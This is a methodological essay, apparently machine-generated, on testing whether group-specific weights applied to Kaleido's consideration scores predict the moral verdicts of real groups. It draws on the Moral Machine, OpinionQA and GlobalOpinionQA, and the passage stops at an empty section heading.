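# Testing whether weighted consideration scores reproduce real groups' moral judgments

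## Consideration scores, group weights and the claim under test

A consideration-scoring system is a program that judges an action by listing the values, rights and duties that bear on it (its considerations). It gives each consideration one number for how much it bears on the action and another for whether it counts for or against, then adds up the results to reach a verdict. The design is based on value pluralism, the philosophical view that there are many separate goods, such as honesty and friendship, which don't all reduce to a single "supervalue". On that view, two people can agree about everything at stake in an action and still disagree about whether to do it, because one of them gives more weight to honesty.

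If people mostly differ in how much each consideration counts, a system could use one set of scores for everybody and a separate weight profile for each group, which is a list of numbers for how much each consideration counts for that group. The same scores would then yield the verdict of nurses, Brazilians or religious conservatives, depending on the profile.

Whether weighted scores reproduce a group's moral judgments is an empirical question, and the method could fail in two ways. A group's weights might not predict its verdicts on dilemmas that were not used to set them. Or the scores, which stay fixed while the weights change, might already reflect one population's perspective, in which case no choice of weights could fully correct for it.

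### How Kaleido produces its scores

The main worked example is Kaleido, a language model that Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023). It is small and now old, but its makers published the formula, data and code, so readers can inspect every step.

The ValuePrism dataset began with 1.3 million queries that members of the public had typed into the online demo of Delphi, an earlier model for moral judgment. Filtering left 31,000 short descriptions of situations, such as "Gambling with my boss". For each situation, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, listed relevant considerations (values, rights and duties). It briefly explained each one and labeled it as supporting the action, opposing it, or doing either depending on context. The dataset holds 218,000 considerations, about seven per situation, and cost $1,043.80 to generate.

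Crowdworkers then checked a tenth of it. All three annotators rated 91% of the considerations as good, and all three accepted 87% of the support-or-oppose labels. The instructions asked whether someone could reasonably raise the consideration, which is a lower bar than sharing it. (A further study asked annotators from different demographic groups whether they agreed.)

Sorensen and colleagues trained Kaleido on this material to generate a consideration for a situation, rate its relevance, rate its valence (support, oppose or either) and explain the connection. For relevance, the positive training examples were considerations that GPT-4 had listed for the situation, and the negative examples were considerations it had listed for other situations. A relevance score of 0.95 therefore means roughly that GPT-4 would very probably have listed the consideration for that situation, and the score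 tracks human ratings of relevance only loosely.

Given a new situation, the system generates 100 candidate considerations, drops those with low relevance, and removes near-repeats by comparing their wording. About eight survive. The code page for *Value Kaleidoscope* shows real output for "Biking to work instead of driving":

| Consideration | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
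| Duty to be environmentally responsible | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Right to choose one's mode of transportation | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Environmental sustainability | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Health and fitness | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Right to a clean environment | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Duty to obey traffic laws | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Convenience | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
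| Duty to promote health | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

### From scores to a verdict

Kaleido's main purpose is to lay out considerations, but Sorensen and colleagues add a simple rule that turns them into a judgment:

V(a) = Σ_v R(v|a) × V(v|a)

Here a is the action and v runs over the considerations that survived filtering. R(v|a) is the relevance of consideration v to the action, and V(v|a) is its valence. Valence is a set of three probabilities (supports, opposes, either) that sum to one, so V(a) is a set of three totals. For the action "cycling to work", the totals are about 5.37 for support, 0.74 for opposition and 1.81 for either. Dividing each by the total relevance gives 68%, 9% and 23%, and the verdict is support.

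When the three shares are close together, the considerations conflict, and people might be expected to disagree more. Sorensen and colleagues tested this using entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. A cut-off on entropy separated high-ambiguity from low-ambiguity moral scenarios with 81% accuracy in one dataset, and more controversial social norms from less controversial ones with 70% accuracy in another. So the scores hold some information about which actions people disagree on, but they do not show who takes which side.

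A single signed number makes group comparisons easier, and the natural choice is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition. Convenience then gets 0.03 − 0.75 = −0.72 for the cycling case. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used Kaleido as a scorer but counted support as 1, either as 0.5 and opposition as 0. Doubling that score and subtracting 1 gives the same signed number. The signed version is easier to use in a sum because zero marks the point of balance.

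Both reductions lose information. A consideration that is certain to depend on context and one that is equally likely to support or oppose both score zero, although the second might divide two groups.

Adding up the scores also counts overlapping considerations more than once, as one of Kaleido's published outputs shows. For "Driving at the maximum speed of the road", the system returned eight considerations. Only efficiency supports the action, and six oppose it, including rule-following, law-abiding behavior and the duty to follow traffic laws. These three are nearly the same consideration, and the sum counts it three times. It is also odd that they oppose the action, since traffic laws permit driving at the speed limit. If a group cares a lot about rules, a large weight on rule-following will push its computed verdict further against a legal act.

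### Adding a group's weights

The group version puts one more factor into each term:

V_g(a) = Σ_v w_g(v) × R(v|a) × V(v|a)

The new factor, w_g(v), is the weight of consideration v for group g. The relevance and valence scores are the same for every group. Sorensen and colleagues note that users can steer the system by giving zero weight to values they do not wish to consider, but they do not estimate weights for any group or compare weighted verdicts with a group's own.

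Changing the weights can reverse the system's judgment. In an invented example, the system judges a lie told to protect a friend's feelings, using two considerations. Honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and a valence of −0.8, so its term is −0.72. The friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.95 and a valence of +0.7, so its term is +0.665. With both weights at 1, the total is −0.055, and the system narrowly opposes the lie. For a group that weights honesty at 0.8 and the friend's well-being at 1.2, the terms become −0.576 and +0.798, the total is +0.222, and the system supports the lie.

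The verdict depends only on the ratio of the two weights, so doubling both does not change it. It flips when a group weights well-being more than about 1.08 times as heavily as honesty (0.72 divided by 0.665). A small difference in weights can therefore decide this case, whereas in the cycling case the total turns negative only if a group weights convenience more than seven and a half times as heavily as everything else.

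Weights can also reverse a verdict only if the list includes considerations on both sides. For "Stealing candy from a baby", Kaleido returned seven considerations, all labeled as opposing. If those labels become negative numbers, no profile of positive weights yields support. That seems right for stealing candy, but it would be a serious limit for an action that some real group approves of for a reason the scorer never lists or lists with the wrong sign. If a group holds that a kind lie is no breach of honesty at all, its members disagree with the score of −0.8, but the formula cannot record that disagreement. It can only approximate their view with a low weight on honesty, which would then misstate the group's view of fraud.

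Giving each consideration its own weight would also be impractical. ValuePrism contains about 4,200 distinct values, 4,600 distinct rights and 12,800 distinct duties, so each group would need more than 21,000 weights. Researchers first have to merge these considerations into broader categories. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, where they used Kaleido to extract values from people's written reasons for their judgments on everyday dilemmas. This produced 3,783 different expressions, many of them as narrow as "emotional well-being of Michael". Automatic clustering and a review by five annotators reduced these to 60 categories. Sixty weights are far more manageable, but every merger assumes that a group gives everything in a category the same weight.

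Neither of these later uses of Kaleido tests the group-weighted sum. Russo and colleagues put weighted lists of values into a language model's prompt and had the model produce the verdict, without explicitly summing scores. Their lists also varied with the topic of the dilemma, not with the group. Adams and colleagues did use a calculation to choose between responses, but with target levels instead of weights. For example, a user might want a response high in care and low in authority, and the system picks the response whose scores are closest to that target. With Kaleido as the scorer, this method did only marginally better than picking at random. The correct answers in that test came from labels on the responses, not from any group's verdicts, so the result is stronger evidence against Kaleido's scores for that task than against weighting. Adams and colleagues leave objectives that weight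 attributes unequally to future work.

### How accurate the unweighted sum is

Sorensen and colleagues did test the sum with every weight equal, using four sets of moral labels from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a large collection of human judgments of moral acceptability. The sum was not trained on these labels. They compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label and with that of Delphi, which was trained on labeled judgments. All figures are percentages.

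| Label set | Equal-weight sum | After recalibration | Commonest label | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (online speech) | 64.4 | 69.3 | 63.1 | 82.9 |
| ETHICS (ethical judgments) | 77.9 | 78.0 | 51.6 | 86.2 |
| Moral Stories (actions in short stories) | 75.4 | 76.2 | 50.0 | 86.5 |
| Social Chemistry (social norms) | 48.2 | 63.0 | 46.7 | 78.0 |

On ETHICS and Moral Stories, the sum beats always guessing the most common label by about 25 points, a large gain for such a simple rule. On the other two sets, it beats that guess by less than two points. ETHICS and Moral Stories are also easier tasks because they have only two possible answers, and the researchers set the "either" probability to zero for them, while the other two sets also have a neutral answer. Delphi beats the sum on all four sets, by 8 to 30 points.

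To recalibrate the system, the researchers fitted a small logistic regression (a standard method for turning scores into category probabilities) from its outputs to the labels. This added 14.8 points on Social Chemistry, 4.9 on Social Bias Frames, and less than one point on the two-answer sets. It changed only the step from total to label, not the considerations or their scores.

If weights fitted to a group's verdicts raise accuracy by ten points over the raw equal-weight sum, the gain could come entirely from where the boundaries between verdicts are set. On Social Chemistry, moving the boundary between "acceptable" and "neutral" was enough to raise accuracy by more than ten points without any group weights. A fair test of group weights therefore compares them with an equal-weight sum that has been recalibrated in the same way.

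The four label sets also have one answer per item, so they can be used to measure how far the sum agrees with a general pool of annotators, but not whether different weights would make it agree with different groups. The documentation for ValuePrism rules out using it for real-world decision-making or advice.

### Fitting, predicting and describing

Saying that a weight profile "captures" a group's morality may mean that the weights reproduce verdicts the group has already given, that they predict verdicts it has yet to give, or that they describe what its members care about. Weights can reproduce past verdicts without predicting new ones, and they can predict new ones without describing what members care about.

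With enough weights, reproducing known verdicts is nearly automatic. Suppose a researcher has a group's verdicts on 40 situations and gives every distinct consideration its own weight. At about eight considerations per situation, there are over 300 considerations, many of which will appear only once. If a situation has a supporting and an opposing consideration that appear nowhere else, the researcher can get either verdict by raising one weight or the other. If most situations are like this, the researcher can match the group's verdicts almost perfectly, and could match 40 random verdicts equally well.

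Statisticians call this overfitting, and it also happens in less extreme cases. *Description, prediction and causation*, a discussion of methods in child development research, recounts a demonstration with 100 cases of random data and 51 unrelated variables. A regression using 50 of the variables to predict the remaining one appeared to explain 60% of the variance, when the true figure was zero. The four best predictors alone appeared to explain 18%, with a very small p-value.

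So a claim to predict verdicts needs testing on held-out items, meaning dilemmas not used to estimate the weights. Moral verdicts may be easier to predict than choices between gambles, but research on those choices gives reason not to rely on a good fit. Expected utility theory also computes a weighted sum, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk* argues that such theories can easily fit their parameters to data after the fact, but that "the real test is in prediction, not fitting". It cites Friedman and Sunder's review of the literature from 1950 to 2010, which concluded that nobody had yet found utility functions useful for predicting choices outside the sample.

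Russo and colleagues' value profiles cut the average gap between people and models, measured as the difference in the share of "acceptable" judgments, from 22 percentage points to 8. But they estimated how often people invoke each value from all the human reasons in the dataset, including those given for the dilemmas under test. The profiles contained no verdicts, so this is much better than fitting the answers directly, but it does not show how well the method would work on dilemmas for which no human reasons exist.

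People agree about most everyday actions, so a weight profile can score well by getting the easy cases right. A correct prediction is evidence for a particular group's weights only if some other group's weights would have predicted the wrong judgment.

The third claim, that the weights describe what a group cares about, goes further than the first two. The weights describe the model's arithmetic, and it takes separate evidence to show that the people work the same way. *Putting Psychology to the Test* separates two traditions of judging models in psychology. One favors models that researchers can understand and that reproduce particular patterns, while the other considers only how well a model predicts new observations. A weight profile is appealing because it seems to satisfy both, and anyone can read from it that a group has a weight of 1.2 for a friend's well-being and 0.8 for honesty.

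One obstacle is that different profiles can make the same predictions. In the speed-limit example, rule-following, law-abiding behavior and the duty to follow traffic laws all support the same verdict. If they usually appear together with similar scores, a profile with all its weight on rule-following will give almost the same verdicts as one with all its weight on the duty to follow traffic laws. Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish the two profiles, even though they describe the group quite differently.

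The other obstacle is that people may not be adding up weighted considerations at all. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Ten used thresholds or otherwise transformed a patient's features in a way that no single fixed weight describes. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but ignored how many. Some participants just counted the features in each patient's favor. Four changed their opinions during the interview, which is a problem for any method that assumes one stable set of weights. A study of 20 people and one medical question cannot show how common these habits are, but it does show that a weighted sum is a substantive assumption about how people judge.

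In the case of the lie, people would be applying a threshold if they never lied to spare a friend mild embarrassment but always lied to spare a friend real anguish. A weighted sum fitted to their verdicts would give the friend's well-being a middling weight, too high for the first kind of case and too low for the second. If the scorer gives well-being a higher relevance when the anguish is greater, the sum may still predict their verdicts quite well, but the weight would be a poor account of how they decide.

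Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to close this gap for kidney decisions. Their models first learn a rule for each feature (ignore it, apply a threshold, let its effect taper off) and then combine the features into a choice. These models matched or surpassed the accuracy of earlier ones. When two models are equally accurate, accuracy can't show which is closer to how people decide. A claim that a group cares more about loyalty than about fairness therefore needs further evidence that the weights come out much the same when estimated from a different set of dilemmas, that they agree with the reasons members of the group give, and that a rule with thresholds does not explain the same verdicts better.

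## Choosing human judgments to test against

Testing a weight profile requires a set of dilemmas or questions, real people's verdicts on them, and a record of each person's group. Some of the items must also be contested, meaning that the majorities of two groups reach different verdicts, because we can't distinguish the groups' weights using items on which their majorities agree.

Three public datasets come closest to suiting this test. The Moral Machine experiment collected millions of moral choices, but only from volunteers and only about car crashes. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA draw on professional polls, but most of their questions have little to do with morality.

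### The Moral Machine experiment

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and either way it kills one group of one to five characters and spares another. The player clicks on the outcome they prefer. Between June 2016 and December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.6 million of these choices.

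The dilemmas use 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a male executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve cover six attributes, with two dilemmas each on species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. In every dilemma, the website also randomizes whether sparing a group requires a swerve, whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The thirteenth dilemma is entirely random. Because chance decides which attributes go together, young characters are on average no more likely than old ones to be crossing legally, so legal crossing can't explain a difference in how often the two are spared.

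The main result for each attribute is its average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For age, it is

AMCE = P(spared | younger) − P(spared | older)

averaged over everything else that varies in the dilemma. The worldwide figure is 0.49. An age dilemma always sets a younger group against an older one, so the two probabilities add up to one, and players must have spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. The AMCE for staying on course is only 0.06, or about 53% against 47%.

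An AMCE depends on which dilemmas people saw, so it is not a ready-made weight. If half of the age dilemmas had set young against young and old against old, the AMCE for age would have halved without anyone changing their mind. Awad and colleagues made this point about five of the six character attributes, and left a later batch of such dilemmas out of their main results for that reason.

"The Moral Machine experiment" grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters with similar AMCEs. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young is much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also has a weaker preference for humans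 over pets.

These are mostly differences of degree. Awad and colleagues also split players by age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and no split produced two groups that leaned in opposite directions on any attribute, so a dilemma that varies only one attribute will rarely be contested. The useful dilemmas set two attributes against each other, such as a child crossing illegally and an elderly man crossing legally. The design includes many of these, but not every kind. Age dilemmas have equal numbers on both sides, and number dilemmas add extra characters to otherwise identical groups. A choice between one child and three pensioners can therefore come up only in the entirely random dilemmas, which still account for roughly 3 million decisions.

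The data are also spread unevenly. The age dilemmas include about 8,300 distinct cases with more than 700 decisions each on average, enough to see how far people disagree about the same case. The number dilemmas include about 21 million distinct cases, most of which never came up. For the number dilemmas, a tester can check predictions of individual choices but can't compute a majority verdict for each case.

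### Volunteers and forced choices

The players were all volunteers, and Inside Science, a news service, noted that they could all afford internet access. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s.

Awad and colleagues accept that the sample is not representative, but give two reasons to take it seriously. First, they reweighted the answers of US players by age, gender, income and education to match census data, and this changed little except the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. Second, countries culturally further from the United States, as measured from the World Values Survey, made choices further from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). But the reweighting assumes, for example, that young women who played think like young women who didn't, and it covers only one country out of 130. We can therefore use the data to test whether weights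 predict the verdicts of a country's players, but extending the result to its population requires a further assumption.

Country labels are imperfect because they come from IP addresses, which locate a device but don't show where its owner grew up. Some national samples are also tiny. If 100 players from a country each finish one session, they make about 200 choices involving age, so the country's AMCE for age has a margin of error of about 0.12.

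A more serious criticism is that players had no way to say that an attribute shouldn't count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars. Some had to choose which group to save, while others could also choose to treat the two groups equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7% would save women over men, but 97.9% of those offered equal treatment chose it. On the AMCE scale, 87.7% corresponds to about 0.75, so the forced choice gives a very large weight to an attribute that almost everyone would prefer the car to ignore.

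Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering wording in a second study, and support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, though 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender. The reply also reported answers from 585,531 players who, after their dilemmas, could set a slider for each attribute, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The strong preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally reappeared. For gender and fitness, where the dilemmas had shown only weak preferences, the most common setting was equality. The results clearly differed only for social status, where players had favored high-status characters in the dilemmas but then set the slider to equality.

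Each slider started at an estimate of the player's own preference, which may have biased answers towards it. But the pattern was similar among players who moved the slider, and a later study with a different method had similar results. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) replaced "equally" with specific rules, such as staying on course whoever is in the way or choosing at random. Its 102 participants picked the impartial rule 90% of the time for gender and 74% for status, but only 41% for age.

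The Moral Machine is therefore a better guide to how much people care about species, number, age and lawfulness than about gender, fitness or status. A scorer may well list equal treatment as a consideration, but the Moral Machine can't show how much people care about it, because both options in a forced choice favor somebody. If a group weights equality heavily, the weight fitted to gender would mostly describe how its members break a tie.

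### Why the portal's country scores are not weights

The Moral Machine team also runs a public website where anyone can look up a country's results, and its scores are tempting to copy as weights. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, give the formula behind them, which covers 117 countries:

score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE)

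The country with the weakest preference gets 0.00 and the one with the strongest gets 1.00. Japan scores 0.00 on sparing more people, and the United States scores 0.68. Players in every ranked country preferred to spare the larger group, including Japan, where the preference was weakest. If 0.00 were used as Japan's weight, the system would rate saving one person and saving five equally.

Each attribute is also on its own scale. Suppose, with invented figures, that national AMCEs ranged from 0.40 to 0.60 for number and from 0.00 to 0.20 for gender. A country with AMCEs of 0.50 for number and 0.18 for gender would then score 0.50 on number and 0.90 on gender. It would seem to care nearly twice as much about gender as about number, even though its AMCE for number is almost three times its AMCE for gender.

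Ng and Kasneci use the scores only to compare countries on one attribute at a time, which is sound because rescaling doesn't change the countries' order. (They call 0.50 the median, but the formula makes it the midpoint between the two extremes.) Anyone testing weights should start from the raw AMCEs or, better, the individual choices, both of which are public.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

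*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset for comparing language models' answers with those of the US public. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, most with several thousand respondents. Respondents reported their own party, ideology, religion, income, race and other traits, which define 60 groups. The dataset keeps each person's answers and includes survey weights that correct for who took part, so it represents groups much better than the Moral Machine does.

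It covers only the United States, and its estimates for small groups are still imprecise. A religious group that makes up 2% of a 2,500-person poll has 50 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Narrowing the group further, for example to older women, leaves even fewer people.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset suited to comparisons between countries. It has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, it gives the share of a country's respondents who chose each answer, though some questions lack data for some countries.

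The dataset gives only country averages, with no individual answers or results for groups within countries. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show why this matters with an example in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Suppose a country has two groups of equal size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. The national figure is 50%. A model that swapped the two groups' percentages would still match that figure perfectly. A weight profile that fits a country's averages may therefore not describe anyone who lives there.

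### How many survey questions ask for a moral verdict

Most questions in OpinionQA ask what people experience, expect, worry about or believe to be true. For example, one asks whether people trust their partner with money, and another asks whether organic vegetables are healthier. No set of values and duties could be expected to predict the answers to such questions.

Santurkar and colleagues print one example question per topic, which allows a rough estimate of how many moral verdicts OpinionQA contains. Of nearly 40 examples, about four ask whether an action or practice is acceptable, permissible or required. They concern abortion, flying drones near crime scenes, genetic engineering of animals for transplants, and whether gun owners should warn visitors with children about guns in the house. About six more ask what governments or institutions should do, for example about prison sentences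 or college admissions. At those rates, OpinionQA would contain about 150 moral verdicts if only the first kind counts and 400 if both do. The true figure could easily be half or double that, because the examples are not a random sample. Only four questions in OpinionQA are explicitly about abortion, for instance.

Explicit moral verdicts probably make up an even smaller share of GlobalOpinionQA. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey has 19 questions on whether actions such as cheating on taxes or euthanasia can be justified, and Pew has a series on moral acceptability covering eight topics. If the dataset includes all of these, they make up about 1% of it. The count would be much higher if it included questions about what governments and employers should do, such as whether employers should favor citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

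Someone has to label which questions in both datasets count as moral, and they should do so before seeing any predictions. Otherwise, they could adjust the definition of "moral" to keep the questions on which the weights do well.

### Turning a survey question into an action

A scorer of Kaleido's kind rates short descriptions of actions, so each item needs rewriting. One of the Pew questions in GlobalOpinionQA is whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue, and some respondents answered that it depends on the situation. The conversion goes as follows:

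1. Write the action without the question around it: "Two unmarried adults having sex".
2. Have the scorer list considerations, such as personal freedom or religious duty, with their relevance and valence, and use the group's weights to compute a total.
3. Decide which answers count as support and which as opposition.
4. Turn the group's answers into a verdict and compare it with the sign of the total.

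The third step requires more judgment than it seems to. Durmus and colleagues report that 42.1% of Russian respondents answered "morally acceptable" and about 31% "morally unacceptable", which leaves about 27% for all other answers. If the tester drops those other answers, 58% of the remaining respondents approve. If the tester counts them all as approval, 69% approve. If the tester keeps them as a separate category, Russia has no majority verdict.

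The answer "not a moral issue" is especially awkward to match to a total. Someone who gives it presumably thinks the act is permitted but sees no values or duties at stake, so the matching total is close to zero. Two strong, conflicting considerations also give a total close to zero, which means the formula can't distinguish indifference from a dilemma.

It is also easy to extract the wrong action from a policy question. Pew asked whether people should be able to make statements calling for violent protests or whether the government should be able to prevent them. The action to score is "The government preventing people from calling for violent protests", not "Calling for a violent protest", because many people condemn such calls and still oppose a ban.

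### Turning a car dilemma into two actions

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) describes a typical Moral Machine dilemma. An empty car can either stay on course and kill a girl, an old woman and a dog crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an infant, a woman and a dog crossing legally. The paper's models of players' choices represent such a dilemma as 42 numbers: how many of each of the 20 characters are on each side, which side the car is heading for, and who has the signal. A written version of the dilemma should contain the same facts.

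1. Write each option as an action, in matching words: "Staying on course, which kills a girl, an old woman and a dog who are crossing illegally and spares an infant, a woman and a dog who are crossing legally", and the same for swerving.
2. Score the two actions separately and apply the same weights to both.
3. Subtract one total from the other. The option with the higher total is the predicted choice, and a larger gap should mean a larger majority.

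Both actions kill people, so both totals will probably be well below zero. If staying scores −3.1 and swerving −2.8 (invented figures), the prediction is to swerve, but it depends on a gap of 0.3, which is small compared with either total. The right to life counts about equally against both actions, so it cancels out. Small errors in the remaining scores, or a slight difference in wording, could reverse the result. A careful tester would therefore average the scores of several paraphrases of each option.

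The scores may also fail to reflect the number of victims. Kaleido's relevance score can't exceed 1, so the right to life will score close to 1 whether one person dies or five. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this by giving each type of character a value and multiplying it by how many there are. A consideration scorer can reflect numbers only if it lists something like "minimizing loss of life" and rates it differently for the two options. Otherwise, the test will fail on one of the strongest preferences in the data because of the conversion, not the group's weights.

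Most players also judged from pictures, though they could click a button to read a text description. Awad and colleagues found larger effects among players who did. The scorer always gets the text, which identifies a figure as an executive or a homeless person, a detail some players may have missed.

### Labels that no group gave

ValuePrism, the dataset used to train Kaleido, is unsuitable as a fourth candidate because its support-or-oppose labels came from GPT-4. Crowdworkers checked a sample of the labels but did not give their own verdicts on the actions. Because Kaleido learned from these labels, testing its scores against them would mostly measure how well it imitates GPT-4.

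Asking a language model to answer as a member of a group can't replace asking the group's real members either. When Durmus and colleagues had a model answer the question about unmarried sex as a Russian would, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, more than twice the share of actual Russian respondents who chose that answer. Wu and Bodhwani likewise don't treat synthetic perspectives as estimates of what a population thinks.

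The table matches the datasets to the questions that a tester might want to answer.

| Question | Moral Machine | OpinionQA | GlobalOpinionQA | ValuePrism labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do a country's weights predict its verdicts on new items? | Yes, for volunteers judging car crashes | No, United States only | Yes, on the few moral questions | No |
| Do the weights of a demographic group predict its verdicts? | Yes, for players who filled in the survey, but groups differ little | Yes, on the moral questions | No | No |
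| Do one person's weights predict that person's verdicts? | Yes, but from about 13 choices per session | Yes, if a poll has enough moral questions | No | No |
| How far do people disagree about the same item? | Yes, for dilemmas that came up often | Yes | Yes, within each country | No |
| How much does a group value equal treatment? | No, the choices are forced | Only where a question raises it | Only where a question raises it | No |
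| Does a scorer agree with GPT-4? | No | No | No | Yes |

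## Estimating a group's weights

After choosing the dilemmas, a tester can set the weights by hand, derive them from group members' answers to a questionnaire about their values, or fit them to verdicts that members have already given. Only fitting uses the group's judgments directly, but it needs the most data and risks overfitting.

### Setting weights by hand

Hand-set weights suit an organization that wants a system to follow its policy. *SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that scores how harmful it would be for an AI model to answer a user's request. The system has a separate weight for each of 16 kinds of harmful action, such as defamation. The operator of a chatbot for children could raise the weights on violence and sexual content without collecting any data, and anyone could read the policy from the weights.

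Setting weights by hand works much less well for predicting what a real group thinks. In the kind-lie example, the verdict flips when a friend's well-being counts about 1.08 times as much as honesty. Few people could say whether their own ratio is 1.05 or 1.1, let alone their country's. The right weights also depend on the scorer. If a different scorer gave honesty a valence of −0.4 instead of −0.8, the group's weight on honesty would have to double to produce the same verdicts.

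### Asking people about their values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, took their weights from a nationally representative sample of 959 people in the United States who completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read 57 short descriptions of people and rate from 1 to 6 how similar each person is to them. The items measure 19 values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as tradition and achievement. A respondent's score for a value is their average rating on its items, relative to their own average across all the values.

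To personalize a reply, the system multiplies this score by relevance:

s_v = u_v × r_v

Here u_v is the person's score for value v, and r_v is a language model's rating of how relevant v is to the query (0, 0.5 or 1). The two values with the highest products guide the reply. The obvious profile for a group would be the average of its members' scores.

A questionnaire about values contains no verdicts on the dilemmas, so weights estimated from it can't overfit to those verdicts, and every dilemma can serve as a held-out test item. However, people may not apply the values they endorse in general when they judge a particular case.

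Poole and Jahanbakhsh set out to change the values that a model's replies express, not to predict people's choices, so their results don't settle this question. They compared the ranking of values in each reply with the ranking in the user's profile, using 152 of the 959 profiles. The average rank correlation was 0.13, both with no personalization and when the model was given the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity. Naming the most relevant values in the prompt raised it to 0.37, and adding fine-tuning raised it to 0.52. A language model rated the values in the replies, and human readers noticed a smaller change. When the prompt named the values, readers' ratings of how strongly the replies expressed them rose from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale.

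Computing verdicts from such a profile requires solving two problems. First, the product above has no valence, so it shows which values matter to a case but not which side they favor. Second, the scores are negative for any value that a person ranks below their own average. If someone scores −0.5 on tradition, a weighted sum would subtract points from an action that upholds tradition, although this person may well approve of tradition and simply care more about other things.

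Adding a large enough constant to every score removes the negative weights, but the ratios between the weights depend on the constant. If two values score 0.5 and −0.5, adding 1 makes the first weight three times the second, while adding 2 makes it only 1.67 times as large. The questionnaire provides no basis for choosing between them. A tester could instead choose the constant by fitting two coefficients to a small set of the group's verdicts, one for the equal-weight sum and one for the questionnaire-weighted sum. This requires estimating only two numbers from the verdicts instead of 19.

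### Fitting weights to verdicts

The standard method for fitting weights to yes-or-no verdicts is logistic regression. With scored considerations, it works as follows:

1. Sort the considerations into categories, such as honesty or well-being.
2. For each action, multiply the relevance of each consideration by its signed valence, and add up the products within each category. This gives one number per category, x_k.
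3. Find the weights that make the group's actual verdicts as probable as possible under the formula

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ_k w_k x_k))

The constant b measures how readily the group approves when the considerations cancel out. If 70 of 100 members approve of an action, the regression counts 70 approvals and 30 disapprovals, so it uses the size of the majority as well as its direction. For a choice between two actions, x_k is the difference between their scores.

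The kind lie scores −0.72 on honesty and +0.665 on the friend's well-being. If b is zero and a group's fitted weights are 3 for honesty and 4 for well-being, the total is 0.50 and the formula predicts that 62% of members approve. For a group with these weights swapped, the total is −0.885 and the prediction is 29%.

Doubling the first group's weights to 6 and 8 doesn't change which verdict the model predicts most members will give, but it raises the predicted majority from 62% to 73%. The overall size of the weights therefore reflects how consistent the verdicts are, as well as how much each consideration counts. A group whose members often disagree tends to get smaller weights on every consideration. It makes more sense to compare groups by the ratios between their weights than by the weights' raw size.

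### Merging categories

Most of Kaleido's thousands of distinct considerations appear too rarely for a regression to estimate their weights, so researchers merge them first. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) used Kaleido to list the values, rights and duties raised by requests to an AI system. They then had 100 people in the United States rate 150 of these requests for harmfulness. Their clustering program sorted the considerations by theme into 39 categories. With about eight considerations per request, each category appears about 30 times.

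Recruiting more raters would not have solved this problem. Every rater saw the same requests, so the study's 15,000 ratings cover only 150 distinct sets of scores. More raters would measure opinions of those requests more precisely, but separating the effect of one consideration from another's requires more requests.

Merging by theme also leaves much overlap. The 39 categories include "Honesty and Truthfulness", "Fairness and Honesty Duties", "Duty to Provide Accurate Information" and "Right to Information and Accuracy". A request for help with a fake product review could plausibly score on all four.

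### Correlated scores and penalties

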